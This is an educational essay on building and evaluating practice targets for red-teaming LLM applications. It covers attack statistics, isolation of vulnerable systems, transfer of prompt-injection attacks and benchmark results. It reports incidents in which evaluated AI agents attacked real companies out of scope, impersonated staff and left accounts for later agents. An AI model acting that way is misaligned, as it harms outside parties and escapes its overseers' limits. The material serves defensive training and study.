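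The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when successes are rare. Zhang and colleagues avoided it because its lower end fell below zero for their smallest counts. For an attack that failed all 20 times, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, although 20 failures don't prove that the attack can never work. The Wilson interval is 0% to 16%.

Small differences between trainees' scores therefore mean very little. If a second trainee's attack succeeds four times in 20, the interval is 8% to 42%, which overlaps heavily with the first trainee's. By a standard test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the attacks were equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 20%, the trainer would need about 80 tries of each attack. Sorting trainees into a few broad grades makes more sense than ranking them from one to thirty.

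The same applies to defences, with the advantage that the trainer can run the same attacks against both and look only at those where the results differ. If the two defences give different results on seven attacks and all seven favour the same defence, chance alone would produce so one-sided a result less than 2% of the time. Both defences need the same model, number of tries and judge.

A defence in ordinary code needs far fewer tries. The direct test of the mock bank's transaction tool gives the same result every time, so repeating it twenty times would add nothing. The trainer should still test different kinds of wrong customer number.

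## Keeping a deliberately weak system isolated

Someone who breaks into the mock bank should gain only a flag. The program becomes a real target if the trainer puts it on the public internet, gives it a live API key, connects it to a real mailbox or runs it with cloud permissions it doesn't need.

### Training applications left on the internet

Pentera (2026), which sells security testing, announced on 21 January that it had found DVWA and similar training applications open to anyone on the internet, some run by large security companies. E.V.A. Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025) appears to describe the same research, so the findings may be older than the announcement.

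Pentera chose ten applications with known flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server. It listed features that identify each application, such as the icon in the browser tab, and searched for them with Shodan and Censys, search engines for machines connected to the internet. The searches returned more than 10,000 results. Pentera removed duplicates, dead addresses and decoys, then broke into the servers on the three largest cloud services to see what else those servers gave access to.

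| What Pentera found | Count |
|---|---|
| Live, vulnerable applications | 1,926 |
| Servers running them | 1,626 |
| Servers on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud | 974 |
| Sets of cloud credentials obtained from those servers | 109 |
| Copies of DVWA | 616 |
| Copies of DVWA with the default password | 334 |
| Copies of DVWA containing attackers' files | About 20% |

The attackers' files included programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Pentera's announcement applies the 20% figure to all the exposed systems, but the full report gives it only for DVWA.

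The credentials are the more serious finding. Programs on a cloud server can request temporary credentials with whatever permissions the owner gave the machine, so an attacker who can run commands there can get them too. Credentials from one server gave Pentera full control of a cloud account belonging to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto replied that it was an isolated training account with no sensitive data. If so, keeping the account separate limited the damage. Credentials from a server linked to Cloudflare gave read access to hundreds of storage areas.

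DVWA needs no cloud permissions, so the trainer should give its machine none. On Google Cloud, the trainer has to do this explicitly, because a new machine gets a default identity unless its owner specifies another.

None of the applications Pentera names contains a language model. An LLM target has the same weaknesses and usually has an API key as well. If the mock bank is on a public address, strangers can chat with it at the trainer's expense, and their requests could get the trainer's account suspended. If they can also run commands on the server, they can copy the key and use it elsewhere.

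A real mailbox is dangerous because anyone who knows the address can send instructions to an assistant that the trainer has made easy to fool, and the assistant can email real people. A mail server that stores messages and never delivers them is enough for the exercise.

### Controls that trainees cannot reach

*Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, the university lab, omits a spending limit as one of its planted flaws. The trainer therefore needs to set a limit outside the application, where a successful attack can't remove it. Every other isolation measure also needs to be outside the application for the same reason.

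The UK's AI Security Institute divides isolation into three parts: which tools a model may use, what keeps it away from the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A trainer needs to consider each one separately because, for example, a Docker container has its own files and processes but can usually still reach the internet by default.

Giving each trainee a separate container keeps trainees from interfering with each other. If the class shares one copy of AI Goat, a false document that one trainee adds can change the chatbot's answers for everyone. But containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let an attacker escape the container. That risk is small for a mock bank with two tools. If trainees are supposed to run commands on the server, a virtual machine is safer because it has its own operating system.

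Blocking outbound traffic stops a hijacked application from attacking other systems or sending data out. The trainer should install all the software in advance, so nobody has to open a route to a download site during the class. Leaks through a displayed image need separate treatment, because the trainee's browser sends the request and a rule on the application's container won't block it. For that exercise, the trainer can run a server inside the practice network that stands in for the attacker's, and let trainees watch the stolen data arrive.

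Invented data limits what a leak can reveal, and a secret planted as a flag for testers to find should not give access to anything. Invented names also need checking, because they may match real ones. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation of an OpenAI model in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the model broke into the real site. Trainers can avoid such a match by using addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which are reserved so that nobody can register them.

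A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen key or a runaway program. The class of thirty would cost about $118 on GPT-6.2 Sol, or just under $4 each. A cap of $10 per trainee leaves room for extra attempts and limits the total loss to $300. A single $300 cap for the class could let one trainee's faulty program use up everyone's budget. The trainer should check that reaching the cap stops requests rather than just sending a warning.

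Better still, the key can stay out of the target altogether. A proxy, or go-between program, can add the key to the bank's requests and pass them to the provider. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax calls this the only way to keep an agent from getting a fixed API key. But a proxy that adds the key to any request will also do so for an attacker. It should forward requests only to the chosen model and run on a different machine from the bank. Each trainee also needs a separate identity at the proxy, or the logs won't show who sent what.

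Resetting the target after each attempt restores changed balances and removes poisoned documents and anything an attacker has installed. The trainer should rebuild the container from a saved image instead of deleting suspicious files, because one script that Pentera found on compromised servers restored itself after deletion.

Finally, the trainer needs logs that trainees can't edit, to see how someone captured a flag and to find out what happened if something goes wrong. The target should send each log entry to another machine as soon as it is written, with permission to add entries but not to change or delete them. The proxy can keep a second record of every request to the model. The logs also need protection because they may contain whatever the trainees got the model to write.

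### With and without a network

A trainer who runs a local model can disconnect the exercise from the internet. This works only if everything the exercise needs is already on the machine, including the model, the embedding model and any code that the chat page would normally download. The simplest check is to disconnect the network the day before and go through the exercise from start to finish.

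*Agent Sandboxing*, a post by the software vendor OpenHands, notes that a team working offline has to keep its own copies of software packages and imitation services up to date. This upkeep is a burden for developers who test new code every day, but it is little work for a course that uses the same mock bank for a year.

An API model needs a connection to its provider, so the trainer can only narrow the opening.

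| | Local model | API model |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | None | From the proxy to the provider |
| API key | None | One identity and one cap per trainee |
| What a runaway program uses up | Processor time | Money and quota |
| Emergency stop | Switch off the machine | Revoke the key and cut the connection |

Switching off the trainer's machine isn't enough with an API model, because a thief could still use a stolen key from somewhere else.

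Even with an API model, most of the target can run without network access. In Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, a main program handles the model's tool calls, while commands and code can run in a separate sandbox, as AISI's *Sandboxing* explains. Only the main program needs a connection to the provider. This split is worth copying in any exercise where the agent can run commands, because an attack is most likely to spread through those commands.

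Some providers also offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's computers. A firewall around the mock bank has no effect on them, so the trainer should leave them off.

A local model isn't automatically private. Many model servers run without a password, so if a trainer opens one to a conference's Wi-Fi, everyone on that network can use it. A separate network for the class prevents this.

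### Choosing something harmless to ask for

Containers and firewalls don't stop a model from showing dangerous text to a trainee. If a trainee gets it to explain how to make a nerve toxin, the instructions appear on the screen and in the logs, and the trainee can take them out of the isolated system with a screenshot. The trainer can avoid this by choosing a harmless goal for the exercise.

The same method of attack can be used for different objectives. Microsoft provides one automated solution for its gradual-escalation labs, a notebook written for the lab where the goal is to elicit profanity about inflation. For the petrol bomb and nerve toxin labs, it tells users to reuse that notebook and replace the objective.

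Harmless goals are also easier to score. Any reviewer can recognise profanity, but judging instructions for a toxin requires someone who knows whether they would work. Other reviewers could easily mistake a confident but useless answer for a success.

A harmless substitute gives the trainee less realistic practice. Developers presumably train models much harder against explaining toxins than against swearing, so an attack that produces profanity may fail on the dangerous request. The provider's filter for violent content also won't flag a rude remark about inflation, so the trainee gets no practice with that filter.

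A secret word in the system prompt is a poorer substitute because extracting it tests how well the model follows the operator's instructions but reveals very little about its safety training.

A trainer can fine-tune an open-weight model to refuse a harmless subject, such as soup recipes. The trainee then attacks a trained refusal, but a successful attack produces only a recipe. A refusal learned from a few hundred examples will probably be easier to break than one the developer built in, but it would work well for teaching.

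For most courses these losses are acceptable. But a team that must test whether a particular model will give dangerous instructions can't substitute a harmless topic, because the result depends on the topic. The team needs the provider's permission, reviewers who know the field and tight control over the transcripts. The mock bank avoids this problem because its transactions are invented, though the attack on them is otherwise real.

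### When the trainee is an AI agent

Teams increasingly use practice targets to measure how well AI agents can attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Their instructions allowed only the intended way of solving each exercise, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

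A written scope is therefore not enough for an agent. If the rules allow attacks only on the mock bank, the network should let the agent reach nothing else. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but in the most serious case a vigilant human volunteer stopped the agent.

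The model made a large difference. AISI's figures imply that nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. These rates are a poor guide to other exercises, because AISI had switched off the providers' cyber filters and had misconfigured the task in some runs. In those runs, the agent wrongly concluded that it had to go out of scope to solve the exercise. A trainer should confirm that an exercise is solvable before giving it to an agent, and should let the agent stop and report that it is stuck.

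One of AISI's agents also left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the container between runs could not have removed these, so a reset works only if the agent can't store anything outside the container.

The incidents continued after July. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports three events in October in which agents from another organisation's evaluation probed the group's site and impersonated its staff. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a security company executive, counts roughly 30 incidents of unauthorised action that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

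How strict the isolation should be depends on the agent. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who say that ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the most capable models, which may need test environments with no outside connection. A small local model attacking a mock bank needs much less isolation, but disconnecting it is so easy that there is little reason not to.

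If some network connection has to remain, one barrier is not enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls meant to keep an agent off the internet even if it compromises its own sandbox or a supporting service. A trainer should therefore put the firewall on a separate machine from the agent. Before each run, the trainer should also try to reach an outside address from inside the agent's container, because a settings mistake is otherwise easy to miss. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its security test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed.

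A person or an automated monitor also has to watch the agent while it works. AISI's agents began acting out of scope on 25 July. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. A trainer can set up a simple version of live monitoring by having the firewall send an alert and pause the agent whenever it blocks a connection. The Australian guidance also recommends testing the emergency shutdown in advance. For the mock bank, this means starting an agent, revoking its key, cutting its network and checking that nothing is still running.

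## Whether success on a practice target carries over to real systems

A trainee who gets another customer's transactions out of the mock bank's assistant has found an attack that works on one application with one model. This doesn't show that the attack would work on other models or on a real bank's assistant, or that the trainee is ready for paid work. Each of these has to be tested separately, by rerunning the attack on other models, trying it on a real service, or testing the trainee on an unfamiliar system.

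### From one model to another

The largest test of transfer between models comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

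Attacks carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on weak models often rely on simple tricks that better-trained models resist.

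These figures probably overstate transfer somewhat, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next. But attacks sometimes failed even when repeated on the model they had originally worked on, so some of the failures to transfer were due to chance.

Security testers sometimes rehearse on a small local model before attacking a commercial one. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested how well attacks carry over from one to the other. They used gradients to tune attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and kept only those that worked on it at least once. These attacks succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

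Searching for attacks directly on GPT-5 worked better. The best method succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the test cases. Hofer and colleagues also found that changing tokens at random worked about as well on Qwen3-4B as following the gradients. This makes access to gradients a weaker reason to use open-weight targets, at least for this kind of attack.

An attacker can also learn too little from an easy target. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an AI attacker that learns from its successes. It never succeeded when trained only on GPT-5.6-Luna, so it had nothing to learn from. After practising first on GPT-4o-mini, it beat Luna in 1.4% of test cases, compared with 87.5% when it started on GPT-5-nano. A test case counted as beaten if any of ten tries worked.

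Yin and colleagues trained and tested an attacker in simulated services. They conclude that each practice target should prepare the attacker to succeed at least occasionally against the next one. After further training against a stronger model, the attacker also succeeded against six models it had never practised on, in 22–95% of test cases.

Trainees whose attacks all fail can still learn by reading the log or asking the instructor what went wrong. Even so, an old model such as GPT-4o is probably a good target for learning what prompt injection is, though a poor one for learning what works on current models.

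### The same attacks on eight agents

The competition mostly compared models, whereas *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole agents, including the framework, which is the software that passes text to the model and runs its tool calls. The researchers built more than 50 simulated services in 14 fields, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The project took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours.

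The benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 red-teaming tasks. An outsider indirectly attacks an innocent user's agent in 1,998 of the red-teaming tasks, and the user is the attacker in the other 1,878. An AI attacker had up to ten rounds to tune each attack on an agent that ran GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that succeeded, then replayed them unchanged on eight other agents. A program judged whether each attack had worked by checking the final state of the services.

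| Framework | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
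| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

A good share of the attacks carried over to agents with a different model, a different framework or both. An attacker who tuned attacks for each agent would presumably do better. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, which is true for direct attacks, but GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw resisted indirect attacks better.

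GPT-5.2 ran in two frameworks, which helps show whether the model or the application matters more. Moving it from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points for indirect attacks and 20 for direct ones. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 within OpenClaw lowered the rate by 18 points for indirect attacks and 10 for direct ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the framework matters most for the majority of agents, but their figures suggest that both matter, and only GPT-5.2 ran in more than one framework.

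The comparison may also make OpenClaw look more resistant to attack than it is. The AI attacker tuned its attacks on an agent in OpenAI's framework, so some of them may depend on how that framework presents text to the model. A fairer test would include a second set of attacks, tuned in OpenClaw and replayed in OpenAI's framework.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed only 36.2% of its ordinary tasks, so its fairly low rate of successful indirect attacks is weak evidence that it is secure. Dividing the attack rate by the completion rate, as for the small local models, gives about 79%, the highest of the eight. The same calculation gives about 21% for GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw.

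The correction is very rough here because it assumes that the attackers' tasks are as hard as the ordinary ones. In the medical setting, indirect attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 62.1% of the time, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its ordinary tasks, so the attackers' tasks must have been easier.

Results also depended on where the attacker could write. With Gemini 3 Pro, attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time when placed in a tool's description, but 26.7% when placed in data returned by a service. A malicious payment description in the mock bank is an example of returned data, so a team that tested only payment descriptions could badly underestimate the risk of connecting the same agent to an outside MCP server.

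### From a simulated service to a real one

Chen and colleagues gave their simulated services tools with the same names, descriptions, inputs and return formats as those of the real services, and say this will make their results transfer faithfully. They infer this from the matching interfaces. Their main evaluation used only the simulated services and did not compare the results with those from a live service.

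When a copy of a service has the same interface as the real one, it is reasonable to infer that the model's decisions will carry over. If a copy of PayPal returns the same text as the real one, the model will probably behave the same way. A matching interface is much weaker evidence about what happens after the tool call, because the real service might hold the payment for review and the copy might not.

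*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with a real service. It studied AI agents that automatically review code submitted by strangers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. The researchers created temporary projects on GitHub, ran the real review process and then deleted the projects. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked. The researchers then checked what three simulated test environments would have predicted.

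| Simulation | Real successes predicted, out of 14 | False alarms, out of 55 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with reality more often than AgentDojo only because most attacks failed and they predicted that every attack would fail.

The simulation's errors came from details of the real system that were missing from the simulation. GitHub's usual setup step writes an access token to a settings file that a hijacked agent could read. The simulated computer had no such file, so the same attack found nothing. The fix is to store the token where the agent can't read it. In other cases, the simulation wrongly predicted success because the real system blocked network traffic or hid secrets from the agent.

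AgentDojo's miss rate of 71.4% shouldn't be applied to other settings. It is based on only 14 real successes, so its 95% interval runs from 45% to 88%. Isbarov and colleagues also deliberately included attacks that depend on the state of the live system, which the simulations were not designed to copy. The researchers expect that adding the missing details to the simulations would narrow the gap.

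Attacks developed in simulation can work on real products. *QueryIPI* (2025) tuned an attack on simulated coding agents and then tried it on five real ones, where it succeeded 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 2% for a simpler attack. The tuned attack succeeded less often than in simulation, which *QueryIPI* attributes partly to defences that the companies don't disclose.

Simulating the model is riskier. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied assistants that read security logs, and compared GPT-4o-mini with a simple program that imitated a model's reactions. The program predicted that one plain attack would succeed 92% of the time, but the attack never worked on GPT-4o-mini. For another attack, the predicted success rate was 95% and the real rate was 96%. The program's designers had relied on older research about which attacks work. A trainer who uses prepared model replies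 in an exercise should therefore compare them with a current model's answers.

A test can also use real services without affecting anyone's product. *LivePI* (2026) ran the OpenClaw agent on a rented server with saved files, network services and a real cryptocurrency wallet that held a limited test balance. This approach still has the usual drawbacks of testing on real accounts.

A trainee learns from the mock bank what to look for, but a real bank's transaction tool may well include the check that the mock bank's lacks. Only an authorised test of the real bank can show whether it has the flaw.

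### When an AI agent can solve the exercise

Trainers can no longer assume that a person captured a flag. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 challenges from Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking AI systems. Most models had ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Share of all runs that succeeded |
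|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

The six best models succeeded in an average of 49% of runs on prompt injection, but only 7% on exploiting the surrounding system. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, and the challenges that no model solved in 2025 don't reliably show what agents can't do today.

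Dawson and colleagues also report that agents solved hard challenges more than 5,000 times faster than people, but this comparison is doubtful. People took an average of 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days, on one challenge, so the recorded time almost certainly includes sleep and other activities. The agents also had internet access and most of the challenges were public, so some agents could have found published solutions.

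More recent AI attackers need little help. In DTap's customer-management tasks, the attacker succeeded about 37% of the time on its first attempt, more than 85% of the time within three attempts, and almost always within ten. Capturing a flag in an unsupervised exercise may now show only that the trainee has access to a good agent.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, describe a hacking competition that allows AI help and tries to address this problem. Teams must submit their AI conversations or the agent's full record of actions, and a correct flag earns nothing if the record doesn't show how they got it. The organisers also cut solved challenges from 50% of the score in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and raised creativity from 30% to 50%. Creativity is harder to grade consistently, so the new scores may be less reliable even if they measure something more useful.

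A trainer has to decide which skill the exercise should measure. To measure unaided skill, the trainer can supervise the class and forbid agents. If the trainees will use agents at work, the trainer could give them an agent's report listing ten supposed flaws in the mock bank, some of them false, and ask which are real and how to fix them. The old exercise is still useful for teaching beginners.

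### Whether people learn from practice targets

No published trial in the computer science literature seems to measure AI red teamers' skill before and after training, or to compare people who trained on practice targets with people who didn't. Xi and colleagues studied solve rates and the designs of students' agents. These show how well teams performed but not how much they learned, since a team that solves many challenges may already have been skilled.

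The closest comparison is from ordinary programming. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared planted flaws with textbook examples for teaching students to write secure code. An instructor checked the planted flaws and wrote the same kind of reflection questions for everyone. A trainer could adapt this design for AI red teaming.

A useful trial would randomly assign half the trainees to practise on the mock bank and the other half to spend the same time reading about its flaws. Both groups would then test an unfamiliar application, and graders who didn't know which group each person was in would count the real flaws, false reports and working repairs. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other found a given flaw, the trial would need nearly 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody seems to have run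 such a trial, which may be because it would take more than six classes of thirty.

Other studies suggest which skills might not carry over. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined more than 17,000 messages to chatbots that educators had built. The educators' tests covered 91% of the kinds of legitimate use that people later attempted, but only 26% of the adversarial kinds, such as trying to get the chatbot to write an assignment. The educators had written rules against misuse but hadn't tried to break them. The study didn't test training, but it suggests that people need practice in deciding what to attack, which they don't get from an exercise that names the target and the flag.

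*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and found that their instructions varied widely, including in how specific they were about risks and what testers were allowed to do. It argues that instructions can greatly change which attacks testers try and which harms they find. Someone who does well when told to steal a password may do much worse when a client asks whether the assistant is safe. Trainers could end a course with a similarly vague request.

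Public contests are another way to check whether skills carry over. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times and added a three-week bug bounty on agent software that companies use. A trainer could compare former trainees' results there with those of other, similarly experienced entrants. Without that comparison, a good result might only show that talented people choose to take courses.

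### What flags leave out

Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red team should not just hunt for flags but also ask what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could cause a failure in real use. They want this questioning to start before anyone builds the system and continue until its retirement, with legal, policy and other specialists taking part.

For the mock bank, the red team would begin by asking whether customers need an assistant at all. A search box might find their transactions just as well, and an attacker couldn't persuade it to ignore its instructions. The team would also ask who receives reports of flaws, who checks the repairs, and what happens to stored conversations when the bank shuts the assistant down. Trainees can't learn much of this from a practice target, because its designers have already made the important decisions.

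Newer targets test more than the model. DTap compares the frameworks around models, and GitInject tests an agent together with the platform that runs it. But they mostly cover the technical part of the system, and the most effective fix may be a decision about how to use it. In GitInject's setting, a project could require a person to approve each submission before the agent reads it. This blocks the attacks whenever the person withholds approval, but those submissions then get no automatic review. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as a different way of deploying the agent and leave it out of their tests of defences. Majumdar and colleagues would presumably want a red team to ask about this option first.

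Narrow exercises are also practical. A two-day course can't cover all of an organisation's decision-making, and finding a missing permission check gives a trainee clear feedback that a discussion of governance can't. A trainer can still raise some of the wider questions. Before the class sees the mock bank, the trainer could hand out its design, including a proposed tool for transferring money, and ask which features the bank should drop and what could go wrong with the rest. After attacking the finished application, the trainees can compare the flaws they found with the ones they predicted.
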